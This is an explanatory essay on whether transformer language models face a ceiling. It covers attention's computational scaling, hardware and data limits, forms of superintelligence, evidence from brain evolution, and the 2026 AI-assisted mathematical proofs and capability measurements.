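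In shorter texts, multiplying by the weight matrices takes more computation than attention does. Let d be the number of entries in each token's vector and n the number of tokens in the text. In a layer of the original design, multiplying by the weight matrices takes about 12d² multiplications per token. For each earlier token, attention takes d multiplications to score the pair and another d to blend in the value. A token has n/2 earlier tokens on average, so attention takes nd multiplications per token. The two amounts are equal when n = 12d. If d is 10,000, that happens at 120,000 tokens, or about one and a half novels. At a million tokens, attention takes about eight times as much computation as the rest of the layer.

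Researchers have tried for years to reduce this computation. The pseudonymous writer Gwern catalogued dozens of attempts and concluded in mid-2023 that none had replaced the standard transformer in more than a few niches. The sparse attention that DeepSeek introduced in 2025 has been more successful. *IndexCache* (2026) describes how a small component called an indexer gives every earlier token a rough relevance score, and the model then applies full attention only to the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. For a million tokens, this reduces the number of full comparisons from 5 × 10¹¹ to about 2 × 10⁹, a factor of about 240.

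The indexer still has to score every pair of tokens. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) describes this computation as modest, because the indexer typically has four heads and works with much shorter vectors. But if each of its comparisons takes a tenth as much computation as a full one, the total at a million tokens falls about tenfold rather than 240-fold. Since computation still grows with the square of the text's length, the same amount would cover a text only about three times as long. *IndexCache* reduces the computation further by letting layers reuse each other's selections, and *LatentIndex* (2026) also shares work between layers.

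A Miami company called Subquadratic says the work in its selection step itself grows only in proportion to input length. Verdict describes the claim as unverified, and the company has conceded that it didn't train its model from scratch. But the data firm Appen tested the model and reported near-perfect retrieval at 6 and 12 million tokens.

Sparse attention can also miss things. If an answer depends on 10,000 entries scattered through a text, a head that selects 2,048 tokens can't combine them all in one step. The model would have to work through them in stages, as a person would. People never compare every sentence they have read with every other, and a model can also summarise what it has read or search its notes. The square law therefore adds a lot of computation but doesn't limit intelligence much.

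Werbos and Wack compare how attention scales to how the brain's white matter scales, because in both cases communication grows faster than computation. The analogy is loose because white matter grows with the size of the brain, while the number of comparisons attention makes grows with the square of the length of the text. Engineers can add weights to a transformer without causing this quadratic growth.

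### Data and memory traffic

Larger models do face other limits. Wolfram notes that the number of operations needed for training is roughly the number of weights times the number of tokens. Training a model with ten times as many weights on ten times as much text therefore takes about 100 times as much computation, and people haven't written ten times as much good text. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past this shortage fairly smoothly by training models on data from the models' own actions, in simulations and in the real world. This should work best where something can check the results, as a proof checker does in mathematics. It is harder in subjects such as history, where nobody can rerun the events.

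Moving data limits the speed of digital chips in general. A brain stores what it knows in the synapses that do the computing, but a digital chip normally has to fetch weights from memory before it can use them. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each and uses all of them for every token. If its hardware can read 10 terabytes a second, the model can write at most 10 tokens a second for one user, however fast the processors are. Engineers raise this limit by spreading the model over many chips or by designing it to use only some of its weights for each token.

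They can also read each weight once and use it for many conversations at once. The memory limit therefore makes it cheaper to run many copies of a model at moderate speed than one copy very fast. The keys and values can't be shared this way, because each conversation has its own. The title of DeepSeek's 2026 report on V4.1 Flash refers to compressing them.

### What no computer escapes

Some problems stay hard on any machine. Speed barely helps with the exponential searches described earlier, since a computer 100 million times faster than a brain can handle only about 26 more bits in the same time. Legg acknowledged in the Google DeepMind interview that a superintelligence might not be much better than people at some things because of computational complexity.

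A better algorithm can help where more speed can't, and most problems believed to be hard haven't been proved hard. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that a basic problem in logic takes exponential time. Even if a refutation is correct, the problem could still take far more than polynomial time.

Many other processes are what Wolfram calls computationally irreducible, meaning that the only general way to find out what they will do is to run them step by step. In his account, science progresses by finding "pockets of reducibility", where some regularity lets us skip ahead. For example, we can predict an eclipse centuries in advance without simulating every day in between.

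Chaotic systems are also hard to predict because small errors grow. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a million times more precisely would extend the forecast by only 20 days, because 2²⁰ is about a million. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) uses this kind of limit to argue that fears of an all-powerful superintelligence are exaggerated. No system could predict exactly who will commit a crime and when, because nobody has reliable data about people's feelings and circumstances from moment to moment.

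The same work argues that no independent AI could gather the data it needs, because that takes people, instruments and robots. This is true of a program with no access to the world, but an AI could direct laboratories or control the robots itself. The time that experiments take is harder to avoid. If a project needs a year of thinking and a year of experiments, a mind a million times faster would finish the thinking in about 30 seconds but still need the year of experiments. It could save more time only by choosing better experiments or replacing some of them with simulations.

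These limits rule out an all-knowing machine but not superintelligence. People face them too, and nothing suggests human intelligence is already close to them.

### Faster, more numerous or better

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms that superintelligence might take. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary, explains them. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, even if it is no faster.

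A mind can think faster without reasoning in a new way, because the same algorithm can run on a faster machine. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes Bostrom as writing that a mind running a million times faster than a human one would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. To a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, a dropped teacup would seem to take hours to reach the floor.

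*How smart could a superintelligence get?* defends that smaller figure. It appears on the companion website to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, researchers who warn of extinction from AI. The argument is that transistors switch billions of times a second, while neurons fire at most about 100 times. Even if imitating a single firing took 1,000 switches in a row, a computer could think 10,000 times faster than a person.

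That argument is about what hardware allows, and today's language models run much slower than that. By the rough estimate given earlier, a model gets through about as many serial steps in 100 seconds as a person does in an hour, so it is about 36 times faster than a person. Much of the gap between this speed and what the hardware allows comes from the many operations behind each token and the time spent moving data.

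A collective doesn't need a new mode of reasoning either, because each member can think like a person. Genewein and colleagues set their bar for superintelligence at roughly the level of a large collective, since the system would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who worked on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. They estimate that the computing power available to AI, adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a developer who can run one copy of a model today could run 100,000 in five years.

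More minds don't always produce proportionally more results. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, a commenter who had counted major scientific advances claimed that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The commenter blamed poor organisation, since scientists can't read most of what others publish. A physicist replied that the easy discoveries had already been made, and described how experiments on graphene became much harder within a few years. Copies of a model could share findings faster than scientists do, but that wouldn't make the remaining discoveries easier. Adding copies also can't speed up a task in which every step depends on the one before.

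Bostrom thought any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually build the others. If so, an AI that was very fast or ran as many copies might lead to a quality superintelligence even if its own reasoning was ordinary. It is harder to say whether more of the same kind of reasoning could directly produce a better quality of thought, and the only examples so far come from evolution.

### More neurons or a different design

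If people are qualitatively more intelligent than other apes, the cause might be a larger brain or a differently organised one. Suzana Herculano-Houzel's cell counts support the first explanation. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain has the mass and the proportions of grey and white matter expected of a primate brain with that many neurons. Only the number of neurons is unusual. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts it at about three times the number in gorillas and orangutans, and suggests that our superior abilities might simply reflect this difference.

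Design still matters, because adding neurons works better in some designs than in others. A rodent brain that grew to the human count of 86 billion neurons by the usual rodent scaling rule would weigh 45 kilograms, while a human brain weighs 1.4 kilograms. According to figures in Werbos and Wack, doubling the number of neurons roughly doubles the white matter in primates but quadruples it in rodents. Evolution first produced a brain design that could add neurons with less extra tissue, and one branch of primates then grew it further.

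Paul Werbos, who developed an early form of backpropagation in the 1970s, and David Wack go further. They sort vertebrate brains into four levels and argue that no lineage reached a higher level just by adding more of what it already had. Rodents, at the first level, learn only from their own experience. Primates, at the second, can also learn by watching, with the help of mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal does something and when it sees another do it. People, at the third, have a different kind of neuron. In nine of the ten mammal species studied, larger neurons had more ion channels (protein gates) in each patch of membrane, but human neurons had far fewer than this pattern predicts. Werbos and Wack suggest that the energy saved may have gone into long-distance connections. They place whales and dolphins at the fourth level because their cortex lacks the layer that receives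 most sensory input in land mammals.

The finding about human neurons shows a difference that counting cells would miss. It is consistent with Herculano-Houzel's estimate of energy use, which covers the whole brain and would be the same if the energy saved within cells went to more active connections between them. But nobody has shown that this saving made people more intelligent.

The levels themselves are less convincing. Werbos and Wack rank architectures but decline to rank cognition, so their scheme can't show that a higher level thinks better. They also describe crows that teach each other which people are dangerous, although birds have no neocortex. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* reports that elephants, whales and some birds independently evolved abilities much like those of apes, despite having fundamentally different brains.

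Whales are also evidence against judging intelligence by neuron count alone. The pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, more than twice the usual estimate for people, but nobody has observed human-level reasoning in one. The comparison may be unfair, because pilot whales have no hands or writing and researchers have never recorded activity inside a whale's or dolphin's brain during complex behaviour. Gerhard Roth, a neurobiologist who reviewed traits that predict intelligence across species, told Scientific American that only the number of cortical neurons combined with their speed correlates tightly with intelligence. Processing in large brains is somewhat slower.

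*A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* puts more weight on organisation and tries to explain human abilities by how the brain's network is arranged. But neither neurons nor wiring directly explains what people teach each other. Werbos and Wack point out that average IQ scores rose by about 30 points during the twentieth century, while brains stayed biologically the same. Some of the gap between people and apes must likewise come from culture.

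The evolutionary evidence therefore moderately supports the idea that enlarging a suitable design can lead to new abilities, but it can't show that the transformer is such a design. Werbos and Wack place most current AI at the rodent level. That comparison fits language models poorly because they learn mainly from human writing.

### What a larger brain might do

Wolfram has tried to imagine what a much larger brain, biological or artificial, could do. He guesses that the details of its architecture matter little compared with its size and training. Human languages tend to have about 30,000 common words, but a larger brain might handle millions of concepts. It could then express in one word what we need a phrase for, though it would take longer to learn the language.

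A larger brain would probably have a larger working memory too. "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased caught escaped" is grammatical, but most people lose track of who did what. A brain that could hold more unfinished phrases would follow it easily. Wolfram also expects larger brains to cope with more moving parts. People learned to fly helicopters, but they couldn't manage four-rotor drones until digital controllers took over most of the work.

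His most interesting suggestion is that a larger brain might reach higher levels of abstraction. Mathematicians, for example, go from numbers to functions, and then to functions that operate on other functions, and each level takes time to become familiar. A larger brain could also know enough about distant fields to see analogies between them that no person would notice, as Hinton expects language models to do. It could find more shortcuts for working out what a process will do, but not for irreducible processes, which have none.

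All this is speculation, much of it based on Wolfram's decades of designing a programming language. He says most higher abstractions don't feel structurally different once he understands them, because the same patterns of reasoning apply to new things. If that is true in general, a mind that holds a hundred ideas at once could reach conclusions that no unaided person would, by steps that people could still check one at a time.

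## What AI's results so far say about a ceiling on transformers

In 2026, AI systems began to settle questions that generations of mathematicians had failed to settle. Each such success refutes any claimed ceiling below it, though there may still be a higher one. Failures are weaker evidence, because more training may overcome them. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company asked an unreleased version of Claude in the summer to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. Claude failed, although it made progress on a related question. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to a proof than a week earlier, but three months later a mathematician working with Claude had proved it.

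### The proofs of 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out smooth to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 2026) presented a proof that they do, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches, speeding up as it shrinks while its energy stays finite.

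OpenAI used copies of an unreleased model as agents, programs that work on a task by themselves. It divided them into groups whose members could message each other, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth, and others looked for a counterexample. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to answer a similar question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler solution and passed the most useful ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

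On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a stronger result, a heavily AI-assisted proof that the equations can break down with no outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) describes their strategy in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. They had a computer build an approximate solution that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. Alpöge and Buckmaster began working on such problems before OpenAI did, and they have questioned whether OpenAI's proof drew on their work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw their work, but says it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

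Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day. The hypothesis is about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the two organisations that certified it a day later, after running it through several independent checkers.

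Alpöge's account, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives some idea of who did what. An older proof of a simpler version of the hypothesis uses an object that vanishes many times over at the same points, but whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this. Alpöge found a promising toy problem and steered the work towards a similar setting, where a chain of operations called theta lifts could play the same part. Claude then suggested making the chain √X steps long for a sum over the numbers up to X, which is a million steps when X is a trillion. Alpöge wrote that by the end Claude had "far outpaced" him.

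Earlier in November, a system built by the start-up Physical Superintelligence on an unreleased Anthropic model proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The Quantum Insider reported that the system found the proof on the third day of a run. The theorem means that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. Scott Aaronson wrote that human experts had gone through and understood the proof.

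### What the network contributed

OpenAI's agents can't have found the Navier–Stokes proof by writing at random and keeping whatever passed a proof checker. They wrote about 1.3 × 10¹¹ tokens in all on the problem, while a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ texts of just 100 tokens. The checker can't propose proofs, so the network must have been very good at choosing what to try.

It may still have chosen much as a mathematician does. If 10,000 agents shared the writing equally, each produced about 13 million tokens. By the rough estimate given earlier, 10,000 tokens allow about as many steps in series as an hour of human thought, so each agent had the equivalent of 1,300 hours, or about eight months of full-time work. Together, the agents had about 6,500 years. Nobody has put 10,000 mathematicians on one problem for eight months, so we can't say that people reasoning in the ordinary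 way would have failed.

Benjamin Antieau, a mathematician at Northwestern University, said in The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026) that the agents followed an approach that others had been developing for many years. The same article describes how Anima Anandkumar's team at Caltech tackled the Euler equations with a different kind of network, one that combines data with the laws of physics. Networks other than language models can therefore also contribute to this sort of mathematics.

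These successes came from a transformer (or something close to one) combined with long chains of thought, reinforcement learning, tools, proof checkers, many copies of the model and some human direction. OpenAI's account includes no comparison with, say, a recurrent network given the same training and tools, so the proofs are no evidence that a single forward pass reasons in a new way.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus thinks much of the recent improvement comes from symbolic tools, such as code interpreters and programs that verify results, rather than from larger models. Some evidence supports him. Epoch AI found that progress sped up when developers began using more reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and chains of thought, all within a few months of each other. But it found no acceleration in an index based on WeirdML, a set of programming tasks that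 allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests the reason could also be that recent training hasn't focused on working under such restrictions.

If Marcus is right, the result still counts against a low ceiling, because people also do mathematics with tools such as pencil and paper, and we don't judge the limits of the human brain without them. The tools matter more to the question of whether transformers reason in a new way, because when an AI system runs exact code, the exactness comes from the code.

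### Longer tasks, uncertain judgement

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Most of the tasks involve software. METR (2026) found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In November 2026 METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth in a year, and reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. At the old rate it would have reached only about seven hours by November 2026, though the change of tasks makes the comparison inexact.

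Marcus objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar. Suppose a system is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of a task, and completes 27-hour tasks half the time. It would complete 80 percent of tasks that take about 9 hours, but 99 percent only of tasks that take under 25 minutes. Real mistakes don't occur at such a steady rate, but the gap between doing something sometimes and doing it dependably can be very large. Unreliability is less of a problem in mathematics, where a checker can reject failed attempts.

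Models do worse on tasks where there is no way to check the answer. In August 2026 Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, a test in which models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts' labels on 60 percent of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With so few pairs, guessing would usually score between 40 and 60 percent, so the first result was barely distinguishable from guessing and the later drop may be noise. But the newer models still hadn't caught up with people, although models of the same generation were proving famous theorems.

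AI has a milder version of the same weakness in software. In March 2026, METR's *Notes* reported that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests.

This pattern fits an explanation based on training better than one based on attention. Reinforcement learning needs a way to grade answers, but few people can judge whether a research proposal is promising, and the answer may take years to appear. A recurrent network trained the same way would lack the same feedback. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems while struggling to plan a wedding. If so, there would be a real barrier, but it would come from the learning rule rather than the transformer architecture.

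### Predictions that people can now check

Results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, were an early sign that such predictions could be unreliable. Models scored 2 percent when Epoch AI released it in November 2024. OpenAI's o3 scored 25.2 percent a month later, which Epoch AI's director said was far better than the team had expected so soon (Pillay, 2024, *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up*). Forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis were off by decades.

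| Date | Forecast or claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Matt Schwartz bet $200 at even odds on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026 | He won with about six weeks to spare |
| July 2026 | Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s | Alpöge and Claude proved it that November |
| 2026 | Expert forecasters gave a 10 percent chance that another Millennium Prize problem would fall by the end of the year | The Riemann hypothesis fell |
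| October 2026 | Tao thought a proof needed something beyond current AI, and "maybe 2050" | The proof appeared 35 days later |

The forecasters' 10 percent is hardly a mistake, since events with that probability should happen one time in ten. Mowshowitz also collected several of these forecasts to show how surprised people were, so they aren't a fair sample. Most of them are about when AI would do something, rather than about a ceiling on what it can do. Tao's remark is the clearest exception, because he said what current AI could not do. Another mathematician, Jonathan Keating of Oxford, told the Hindustan Times in *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* that he had never expected to see even a weaker version of the hypothesis proved in his lifetime. OpenAI had announced a proof of that version on 6 October.

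It remains unsettled whether AI has made the leaps of creativity that produce new mathematics. In September the Stanford mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid told The Straits Times that it had not yet done so. Tao said in March that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. After a very early look at the proof, he says it seems to draw on the full power of modern number theory. That sounds more like a new connection than a new kind of mathematics, though mathematicians may find new ideas in the proof once they have worked through its 17 million lines.

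### What is public about the designs

Outsiders can't confirm how much of the 2017 design remains in the most capable models. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI described the model as "Transformer-style" but withheld its size and the rest of its architecture. The statement that GPT-6 Astra's serial depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's suggests that Astra doesn't loop through its layers hundreds of times for each token, but it doesn't reveal what those layers contain.

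Developers of open-weight models publish much more. Many of these models split each layer's feed-forward network into a large number of smaller networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion for any one token, so it can store far more than it has to use at each step.

Changes to attention, such as the sparse attention described earlier, depart further from the original transformer. Kimi Linear, an experimental model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October 2025, uses standard attention in only one of every four layers. The other three keep a fixed-size memory, much like the Hebbian matrix M, and update it with each token. This makes the network partly recurrent, so a proof about pure transformers doesn't necessarily apply to it.

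None of these changes removes the separation between training and use, which is Sutskever's main objection, or replaces token prediction, which LeCun wants to move beyond. *Transformer*'s survey of rivals to language models finds little hard evidence that scaling up language models will soon stop working, but notes that several of the field's leading figures still consider scaling a dead end.

### Falling loss

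If transformers were near a plateau, it should show up in pretraining. Developers track a model's loss on text it hasn't seen. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and a lower loss means better predictions. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the losses of the company's own models on its own code, which were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began solving major open problems in mathematics.

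These small differences add up over a text. If the logarithms are natural, a drop from 0.91 to 0.76 multiplies the probability the model assigns to a whole 1,000-token file by e¹⁵⁰, or about 10⁶⁵.

Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's models hardly improved at prediction in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so the company's progress came almost entirely from later stages of training, including training models to reason. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less pretraining computation than GPT-4.5. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the publication Transformer, recalls headlines from late 2024 announcing that scaling was dead. The article attributes the slowdown to a shortage of chips and the discovery of cheaper ways to improve models, and expects scaling to resume.

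METR calculated from OpenAI's figures that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of computation than the last. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing power.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. By comparison, *Transformer* calculated that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ to continue the old pattern of growth. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations would achieve what took 3.6 × 10²⁷ two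 years earlier.

The evidence against a plateau in 2026 is strong, but the exact shape of the curve is less certain. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape partly reflects how OpenAI made the measurements, and the company's sample of unseen text was small. Loss also doesn't measure what a model gains from a chain of thought, and Kaplan considers it an easy metric to game. Loss can't fall forever, because some of any text is unpredictable, and nobody knows how low it can go.

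"Better algorithms" could also include changes to the architecture. If Anthropic and OpenAI have changed the attention mechanism without disclosing it, some of 2026's progress is evidence for the new design rather than the 2017 transformer. Outsiders can't tell how much of the progress came from such changes.

### A successor that AI designs

A ceiling on transformers may not matter much if models can find a better design before they reach it. Byrnes compared the missing algorithm for intelligence to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. AI has now helped find such a proof, so his comparison is now a reason to think AI might find the algorithm too.

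OpenAI says AI has already made "meaningful design contributions" to its most recent models. It thinks a flood of pretraining advances like the one in mathematics is conceivable as soon as 2027, because deep learning researchers have often overlooked simple ideas for years.

METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times and that METR thought AI's own work probably caused most of the speed-up. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the published version. But METR concluded that AI alone can't yet make the most important contributions to training, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder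 Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

A computer can check a proof by logic alone, but a new architecture has to be trained before anyone knows how good it is, and one that works at a small scale, such as the Dragon Hatchling, may not work well at a large one. Each large trial takes a lot of computing power, so someone must decide which proposals to test at that scale, and *TASTE* suggests that models may still be bad at such decisions.

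On the other hand, a computer can calculate a trained network's loss, so AI can try many small designs and keep the best without judging proposals by eye. This should work well for finding networks that predict text more efficiently. It may work badly for finding what Byrnes and Sutskever think is missing, because a network can predict text very well without being able to learn a new profession after training. To find a design that can, developers would need to score learning on the job, which would take longer to test.
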